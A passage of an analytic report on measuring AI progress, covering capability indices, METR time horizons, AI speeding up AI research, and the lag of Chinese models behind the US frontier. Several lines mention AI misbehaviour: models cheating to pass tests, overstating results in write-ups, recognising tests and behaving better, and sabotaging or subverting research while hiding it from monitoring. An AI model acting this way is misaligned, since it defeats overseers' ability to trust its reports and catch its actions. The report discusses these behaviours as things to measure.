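Epoch's 90 per cent range for a record model on 1 January 2027 runs from 166 to 176. If the pace returned to its old rate or suddenly doubled, the record score would fall just outside that range. A gradual acceleration would put the score only 2 points above the steady line by then, so no single model could reveal it. Analysts would need several record models in a row, each further above the line than the last, which would probably take until the middle of 2027. They should also take all the scores from the same edition of the index, because adding new benchmarks changes the fit and can move old scores.

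The first row is worth taking seriously because of how developers built reasoning models. They did it partly by spending much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems. Reinforcement learning took a small share of training compute at first, so it could grow much faster than the total. Once it takes up most of the total, it can grow no faster than the budget, and the pace might drop.

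The best evidence that progress is still accelerating comes from METR's investigation of one company, Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). On an internal version of the ECI, which can include unreleased models, Anthropic's progress from October 2025 to October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months. This estimate is very uncertain, and Zvi Mowshowitz gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

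Epoch's public scores also suggest that Anthropic's progress sped up, though less strongly. Anthropic's best released model improved by 13.5 points a year between October 2024 and September 2025, and by 22 points a year from then until June 2026. But Anthropic was 3 points behind OpenAI in September 2025 and held the record by June 2026, so some of its speed came from catching up. A company that is catching up can double its pace while the frontier advances at the same rate as before, so an agency should not use one developer's trend to measure the frontier's.

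### What a higher score costs

Some of the rise in the index comes from spending more on each answer. Five of the 13 reasoning models that set records are "Pro" versions of OpenAI models, which use more compute to answer a question. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day in April 2026, and the Pro version scored 3 points higher, which is over two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. If developers became more willing to sell very expensive answers, the record could rise faster for a while even if the underlying models were not improving any faster. Tracking the best score available at a fixed price would remove this effect.

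In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two. Costs have fallen much faster on some tests. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

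This is better evidence of how quickly existing abilities spread than of how quickly the frontier advances. Last year's abilities could keep getting cheaper even if the best models stopped improving.

### How long a task a model can finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures AI ability in human working time, a unit anyone can understand.

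The procedure, as set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then gives an AI model six attempts at each task, looks for runs in which the model cheated its way to a pass, and fits a curve of success against task length:

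p = σ(β(ln H − ln t))

Here t is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. This is the same S-shaped curve as in Item Response Theory, except that the difficulty of a task comes from the time a human needs instead of from the models' own scores.

METR found that horizons at 80 per cent success were about five times shorter than at 50 per cent. A model with a ten-hour horizon at 50 per cent would therefore succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about two hours. On the same curve, it would succeed 95 per cent of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes.

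A ten-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do every ten-hour job. METR compares its tasks to work given to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and someone who does know it would need less time. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

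To measure the pace, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the horizon grows from one hour to eight in 21 months, it has doubled three times, once every seven months. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to early 2025. In January, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at about 196 days, but for models since 2024 it was only 89 days. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year and the second by 17.

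The faster recent rate is consistent with the break that Epoch found, but it is based on few models and is partly due to the change of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones.

#### A ruler that is too short

Individual readings have become very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95 per cent range for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no improvement over Opus 4.5 to a 13-fold one.

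The range is so wide because METR had few tasks that the model could not do, and estimating the 50 per cent point requires failures as well as successes. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, the shortest taking one second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. The choice of tasks could often double or halve a result. Correcting a statistical mistake had also lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, with a smaller effect on older ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

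The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reworked the human timings to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. Counting the failures lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons shift together and the slope of the trend line stays the same. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

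Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian used data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Above 30 minutes, it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

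Models could pass through the flat part of the curve quickly without improving much, so some of the earlier growth in horizons probably reflected less improvement than it seemed to. The best models had horizons of about 50 minutes by early 2025, and the growth since then has been on the steeper part of the curve. Fithian's correction therefore can't explain the recent speed, and if anything makes it more impressive.

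METR published a new set of measurements in November that includes tasks far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still growing exponentially, which means their doubling time is constant. If the doubling time kept shrinking, that would be evidence of continuing acceleration, but METR will need to test several more generations of models on the longer tasks to show this.

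### Whether the scores carry over to real work

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

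The most useful result for an agency is that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against the employee standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two lead the ECI with roughly equal scores. The index misses something that matters at work and differs between developers. Epoch is a small research organisation, so a trial based on an intelligence agency's own tasks might rank the models differently.

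Ordinary benchmarks miss, among other things, how reliable models are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, developed from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on one try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

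Small error rates add up over long jobs. If a job has 20 steps, each with a 97 per cent chance of success, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, the chance of finishing is 54 per cent. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models tend to miss, so their exam is useful for finding weak spots but doesn't reliably show how often models fail in everyday use.

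AI companies have begun to publish results from their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use coding agents, which are models that program by themselves. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models.

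In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares such figures with horizons extrapolated from METR's tests and the ECI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured for the same models in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google measured. At that success rate, Naam's figures imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

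The comparison is fair about reliability but probably exaggerates the difference in ability, because researchers sometimes give agents tasks that nobody could do. Naam discusses this objection. If 15 per cent of the tasks are impossible, a perfect agent succeeds on 85 per cent, and a very good one may reach 80 per cent only on the shortest tasks. Impossible tasks affect the 50 per cent horizon much less. OpenAI's agents come close to 50 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, which is more than ten times the 12-minute figure. METR found only a fivefold difference between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons on its own tasks.

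Judgement is harder for the models than coding. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is the uneven pattern that Newman's slow scenario predicted. But models that are poor at judgement could still be improving at it quickly, and one round of tests can't show whether they are.

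The evidence conflicts on whether AI performance on real work is improving as fast as test scores. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, starting from different levels. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. That record covers only four months at one company, and staff may have handed over different kinds of work as the agents improved. An agency could get better evidence by giving every new generation of models the same private work tasks and having the same people grade the results.

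## Is AI speeding up AI research?

A speed-up could matter most in AI research, because each better model might help build the next one faster, as in the *AI 2027* scenario. The leading companies already watch for this loop, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes the thresholds in their safety policies. Anthropic based its threshold on AI that compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI set one of its thresholds at models that help as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

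Companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so AI could be speeding up that research well before any public score changes. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) think progress could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. Their report came out of the July 2025 workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Larsen and Kapoor failed to find a near-term disagreement.

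### What drives the loop and what could slow it

A company could run many copies of an automated researcher at once, day and night, as long as it had the chips. But improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, so the pace of progress depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to double some measure of its models' ability, and each doubling makes its research 1.5 times as fast. If each doubling needs 1.2 times as much research as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7 months. Ten doublings take about four and a half years instead of ten. But if each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, the second takes 16 months and the fifth takes more than three years, even though AI may be doing a growing share of the work. Toner and colleagues call the first outcome "explosion" and the second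 "fizzle".

Experiments also need compute. If a project takes two months of thinking and coding and four months of running experiments on a fixed set of chips, AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would only cut it from six months to four. Whitfill and Wu, cited by Chan and colleagues, argue that compute and thinking are complements in frontier experiments, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other. AI could get around this limit only by learning as much from fewer experiments or from ones that use less compute.

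People also have to check the results, and automated researchers can produce more code and experiments than their human colleagues have time to review. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. It draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers about AI in science generally. But companies can choose to check less, and Toner and colleagues expect competition to push them to do so. Review may therefore slow AI research least when companies are competing most closely.

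Even if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the resulting systems might not be good at everything. Some participants in the CSET workshop thought that AI able to automate AI research would obviously be able to do much else. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data for each field, or slow trial and error in the physical world. If the second group is right, governments would have some time between the automation of AI research and its effects elsewhere.

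### Fourteen things to measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Some concern how well people can still oversee the research, which is relevant to speed because review is one of the things that slow research down.

| Metric | What it would reveal | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether models could do parts of the job | Companies and outside testers | Real projects are longer and vaguer than tests |
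| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Whoever runs the trial | Human skill varies between trials, and some tasks favour one kind of team |
| Staged sabotage by an AI told to misbehave | How much of it the company's monitoring catches | Companies | An AI acting under orders may not behave like one acting unprompted |
| Tests for cheating, sabotage and similar behaviour | How closely people need to watch the AI | Companies and outside testers | Models may recognise the test and behave better |
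| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast methods are improving | Companies, though outsiders can estimate it | Old scores can get cheaper while the best score stays put |
| Staff surveys | Which tasks and teams AI speeds up | Companies | People misjudge their own speed |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI has moved from coding to steering | Companies | Staff may play down AI's role |
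| How researchers use their time | Whether people now direct and check AI instead of doing the work | Companies | Tracking software misses thinking away from the screen |
| Faults in AI-produced work | Whether checking is keeping up | Companies | Each company may define a fault differently |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | How much control the work needs | Companies | The AI may hide its attempts |
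| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people can do the work | Company records, and partly LinkedIn | Hiring also follows funding and the job market |
| Where compute goes | Whether more of it runs AI for the company's own staff | Companies, though outsiders can estimate it from spending | Customer demand and better efficiency also shift it |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Company accounts | Dearer chips and bigger training runs raise it too |
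| What AI may do without approval | How far the company trusts it | Companies | Staff may not follow the written rules |

Compute's share of research spending, which economists would call capital's share, is among the easiest to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

A company that spends $6 billion a year on compute for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75 per cent. The share would rise to 80 per cent if the company bought another $2 billion of compute to run automated researchers, but also if the price of its existing compute went up by a third. An analyst could partly distinguish the two by looking at what the company uses its compute for. Automation should increase the amount that runs coding and research agents for the company's own staff, especially relative to the amount that serves customers.

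To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on each researcher's screen. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI and reviewing its output would be strong evidence of automation, but it would not show that research had sped up. If reviewing took up a growing share of the week, people might be becoming the bottleneck.

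Headcount is hard to interpret. Automation should eventually reduce it, but until then AI makes each researcher more productive, so a company may want more of them. Toner and colleagues point out that in a fast scenario, AI could sideline employees before hiring and firing patterns changed. Staff surveys are cheap to run, but at least one experiment found that AI tools slowed some programmers down, so researchers' impressions of their own speed need checking against other evidence.

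The compute needed to reach a fixed score is closest to what an agency wants to know, because it measures progress in methods directly. But some improvements increase efficiency more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One study found it to be 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one level of compute and 26 times as efficient at a level 30 times higher. A company that only increased its compute could therefore appear to be inventing better methods faster.

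Most of these metrics record automation that has already happened, and the share of work that AI does is a poor guide to the speed of research. By Amdahl's law, if AI does its share of the work instantly, raising that share from 50 to 60 per cent increases research speed from 2 to 2.5 times its original level. A similar rise, from 90 to 99 per cent, increases it from 10 to 100 times. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

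### Conflicting results from late 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety and security report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI was automating some components of the research while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra compute and organisational investment.

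The steady index is more informative than the 88 per cent figure. If AI made the other 12 per cent of code changes instantly, left the rest untouched, and all changes took equal work, coding would be only about 14 per cent faster. But a human contribution could be a day's work or a one-line instruction, so the 88 per cent is also compatible with a large speed-up. The way Google writes code has changed faster than its pace of progress. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25 per cent in October 2024 and 50 per cent by autumn 2025. If the index stayed on its previous trend while the share tripled, writing code was probably not the main limit on progress.

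Six weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, appeared to contradict the report. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that he did not claim the loop runs on its own. Kavukcuoglu also linked self-improvement to the company's faster launches. It launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

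Both statements could be true. A company can release models more often without improving its best one any faster, and AI's help may be making up for problems that are getting harder. The two statements also had different audiences, which could have biased them in different ways. Chan and colleagues worry that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and a safety report invites that bias. A newspaper interview is more likely to invite the one that worries Toner and colleagues, that companies might share information selectively to attract investment. There is no direct evidence of either bias here. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement in the reported remarks, so the index deserves more weight until Google publishes a newer reading.

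By contrast, Mowshowitz reports that METR investigated Anthropic and attributed most of the company's roughly doubled pace to AI doing AI research, though with considerable uncertainty. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up, but outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence. The two companies may really differ, or their internal indices may measure different things.

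Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran them for every model, so a model could not score higher by being better at programming. Each result was compared with the best attempt at that task by any of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempts, so it needed about 43 per cent as much for the same result.

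This matters for the shortage of compute because a company whose experiments all became 2.3 times as efficient would in effect have 2.3 times as many chips for research. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best models in December 2025 needed roughly four times as much compute as the experts. But eight tasks are a small sample, and a recruited expert may know less about a problem than someone who has worked on it inside a company for a year.

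Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gave models a harder kind of problem, and they did much worse. They had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which would add to the reviewers' work. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem, and they already knew of the human method.

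The Epoch test is biased against the models because Epoch picked a method that had worked, and many human researchers given the same problem and budget would presumably have failed to find it too. The result is still consistent with Hong's finding that models tend to reuse existing ideas. Together, the two tests suggest that AI has become good at choosing the next experiment but remains weak at finding a new method, though the tests used different models and one covered only a single problem.

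### Why the same data can fit both sides

Toner and colleagues doubt that such evidence will settle the dispute in advance, because people interpret it using different models of how research works, four of which the paper describes.

| Model of research | AI's share of the work | Pace of progress | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Rises towards all of it | Keeps accelerating | Less and less |
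| Fizzle | Keeps rising | Levels off fairly early | Less and less |
| Amdahl's law | Stops rising before the end | Stays within the limit set by the human tasks | The tasks that AI cannot do |
| Expanding pie | Rises on existing tasks | May be very fast | New tasks that keep appearing |

Each side can explain away evidence against its view. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software tools and predicted that models would catch up quickly once these improved. Those who expect fast progress also think each newly automated task helps automate the next. Those who expect slow progress reply, as Newman does, that these tasks are the easiest to grade, so rapid success on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

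Both sides can also explain the results from late 2026. Google's steady index fits a fizzle and Amdahl's law well, but someone who expects an explosion can read it as the flat part of the curve before the last bottlenecks are removed. Those who expect fast progress can take TasteVal as evidence that AI is becoming capable of research judgement, and treat Epoch's 15 per cent as a starting point. A sceptic can answer that TasteVal's tasks were still tidy enough to score and that invention is what matters. In Heuer's terms, none of these results is very diagnostic on its own.

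### Which observations would move both sides

The workshop's participants nevertheless agreed that better indicators would be highly valuable. The four models differ more in how several indicators move together than in any single one, so an agency could begin to tell them apart by tracking AI's share of the work, the pace of progress and the tasks left to people. Toner and colleagues consider some indicators both especially valuable and feasible to collect now, including measurements of the pace of AI research and the impressions of researchers inside the companies. They also consider data on the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies give to AI highly valuable, though harder to collect.

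Some researchers arrange research tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas and, at the top, setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. TasteVal and Epoch's test have since begun to cover ideas, but nothing comparable covers strategy. The time models take to climb from one rung to the next gives some evidence of when they will reach the top, but it may not give much warning, because clear evidence about the highest rung might appear only shortly before full automation.

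The most useful observation would be the pace of progress at a leading company where AI chooses the research directions as well as carrying them out, and people rarely step in. Suppose the company measures every year how much compute its latest methods need to reach a fixed held-out score, using training runs of one set size and a constant budget for experiments. If that compute had been halving every year and then fell to a quarter in one year and a sixteenth in the next, sceptics could no longer say that AI was automating only the easy parts of research or that more chips explained the gain. If it kept halving at the old rate for two generations of models, a remaining human bottleneck could no longer explain why the explosion some people expect had not happened.

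Training runs of one size would miss improvements that help only at larger scale, so the company would need to repeat the measurement at two or three sizes. It would also have to set the score, the budget and the meaning of "rarely" in advance.

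## How far behind are the followers?

If the leader first reaches a level of capability x on date L(x) and the follower reaches it on date F(x), the capability lag at that level is:

lag(x) = F(x) − L(x)

The measured lag depends on which level of performance an analyst picks. Most analysts take the follower's best score today and measure how long ago the leader first reached it. To get a forward-looking lag, an analyst takes the leader's best score today and estimates how long the follower will need to reach it. This lag is partly a forecast, but it is closer to what a government needs when it plans for a rival's next system.

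The backward and forward figures differ whenever the leader and the follower move at different speeds:

backward lag = score gap / leader's past pace

forward lag = score gap / follower's future pace

Suppose a follower is 8 points behind the leader on the ECI. The leader has been gaining 14 points a year, and the follower gains 10. The leader passed the follower's present level about seven months ago, but the follower will need nearly ten months to reach the leader's present level.

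Scores jump from one model release to the next, so a follower's score rarely equals any leader's exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates the lag in several ways for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. K3's preliminary ECI score fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the lower-scoring model and 4.4 months counting from the higher-scoring one. Straight lines fitted through the American and Chinese records put it at 6.1 months. Fitted lines depend less on individual release dates, but they would hide a sudden break in the trend.

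The measured lag depends on the starting date chosen. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, so counting from internal access instead of the announcement adds six weeks to any lag behind that model.

### Capabilities not yet matched

An analyst who averages only the levels that a follower has already matched will underestimate the lag. Suppose a leader has reached six levels. The follower matched three of them after 4, 5 and 6 months. It has not matched the other three, which the leader reached 2, 9 and 12 months ago. The average lag for the matched levels is 5 months, but the follower has already been behind for 9 and 12 months on two of the others. The error is worst when catching up is getting harder, because the average then leaves out the hardest levels.

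Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each case for as long as it was observed. In the example, five levels went unmatched for at least four months. The follower matched one of them at four months, leaving four-fifths unmatched. It matched one of the remaining four at five months and one of the remaining three at six, leaving three-fifths and then two-fifths. The median lag is six months because that is when the unmatched share first drops below half. The mean could be far higher, and nobody can calculate it until the follower has matched the rest.

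Epoch AI avoids the worst of this problem by measuring the gap between American and Chinese models every day. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and counts the time since an American model first beat it. The gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so a capability that China has not matched keeps raising the average.

By this method, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap was with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. When Epoch published the figure, no Chinese model had beaten OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

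Whether a level counts as matched can depend on the edition of the index. Epoch treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point of each other. In the data behind the seven-month average, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, was 2.2 points short of o3. In a later edition with more benchmark results, the same model was 0.8 points short, which would count as a match. An agency that compares lags over time should therefore recalculate the old ones whenever the index changes.

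### Four months or seven

Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the closed frontier. Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. Mozilla also estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

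But Epoch also found an average gap of 8 ECI points over the same period. The frontier has been rising at 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Most of the difference comes from a generous definition of a match. Epoch treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the resampled versions of the data, so a model that is probably worse can count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months. The remaining month is small enough to come from the timing of releases.

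Kimi K2.6 shows how the stricter rule works. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6, above GPT-5 at 150 but below Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Gemini 3 Pro was then five months old. By 28 May, K2.6 was still the best open-weight model and Gemini 3 Pro was more than six months old, so the lag had grown by over a month.

Epoch says its four-month figure may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models. Six or seven months is a better reading of Epoch's data for a government that wants to know when a rival will definitely have a capability. The four-month figure would suit a defender who wants to know the earliest an attacker might have it.

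#### A gap of 2.7 per cent

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported a gap that sounds far smaller, with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. The scores came from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The gap was 39 points, on a scale where the leading models score around 1,500. On such a scale, a lead of d points translates into an expected share of votes:

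win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d at 39, voters should prefer the American model's answer in about 56 per cent of comparisons, a modest but real lead. The 2.7 per cent figure means almost nothing, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the win rates would stay the same but the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent. Neither figure measures the lag in months, and votes on everyday requests may not reveal differences that appear only on hard ones.

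### Close on some tasks and far behind on others

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, made Chinese developers famous for their speed. It appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Its ECI score was less than 2 points below that of o3-mini, which OpenAI released 11 days after R1.

R1 was much weaker at work that requires a long series of actions. In test results for several generations of models that CAISI published in December 2025, R1 scored 87.5 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPT-5, released more than six months after R1, scored 89.8. On repairs to real software, R1 scored 25 per cent and GPT-5 scored 63. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they scored 17 and 74. DeepSeek soon reduced this weakness with an update in May 2025, which raised R1's software score to 45 and its Cybench score to 36.

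*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's revenue depends on. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but followers now compete in the practical work that R1 did badly, which is an important change.

Even so, one model can lag by very different amounts on different skills. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 93 per cent on one set of competition maths problems, slightly above GPT-5, which was then three months old. On software repairs it scored 56 per cent, while Claude Opus 4, then more than five months old, scored 67. A single figure for Kimi K2 Thinking's lag would have hidden that it still trailed an older model on software repairs, which matter more to an economy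 or an intelligence service than competition maths.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed official measurement of a Chinese model's overall lag is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). In April 2026, CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The results included these comparisons with two American models.

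| Domain | Benchmark and what it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond: hard hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench: rewriting tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience: olympiad and research-style problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
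| Science | GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2: unfamiliar puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | Combined score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the combined scores by applying the simplest form of Item Response Theory to individual tasks. It weighted each domain equally and split that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. To measure the lag, it plotted the scores of 35 models against their release dates, using results from 16 benchmarks. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

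On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points therefore means:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times the odds

If V4 solves a given task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 per cent of the time. If V4 solves it one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about six times in ten.

None of the nine benchmarks seems to show a lead that large. On the hacking puzzles, for example, the odds differ by a factor of about five. The figure of 14 applies to single tasks, and a benchmark's average hides much of the difference between two models when many of its tasks are very easy or very hard for both. Suppose a test has three tasks that V4 solves 1, 50 and 99 per cent of the time, for an average of 50. Multiplying its odds on every task by 14 raises those figures to about 12, 93 and 99.9 per cent, for an average of 69, which only slightly more than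 doubles the odds for the test as a whole.

#### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. This estimate differs from CAISI's because the two come from different tests. CAISI did not accuse DeepSeek of inventing its scores, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly.

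CAISI's results contain evidence for both. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three maths tests and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond, which would suggest a lag of two months or less. But it was 14 to 17 points behind on the hacking puzzles, on PortBench and on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI keeps PortBench private and the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish the relevant ARC-AGI-2 questions, so developers could not have practised on them. The top models also had nearly full marks on the maths tests, which left little room for a gap to appear.

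Contamination alone can't explain the pattern, because V4 also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. V4 may have been weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar problems whether or not it had seen similar questions.

#### Objections to the eight months

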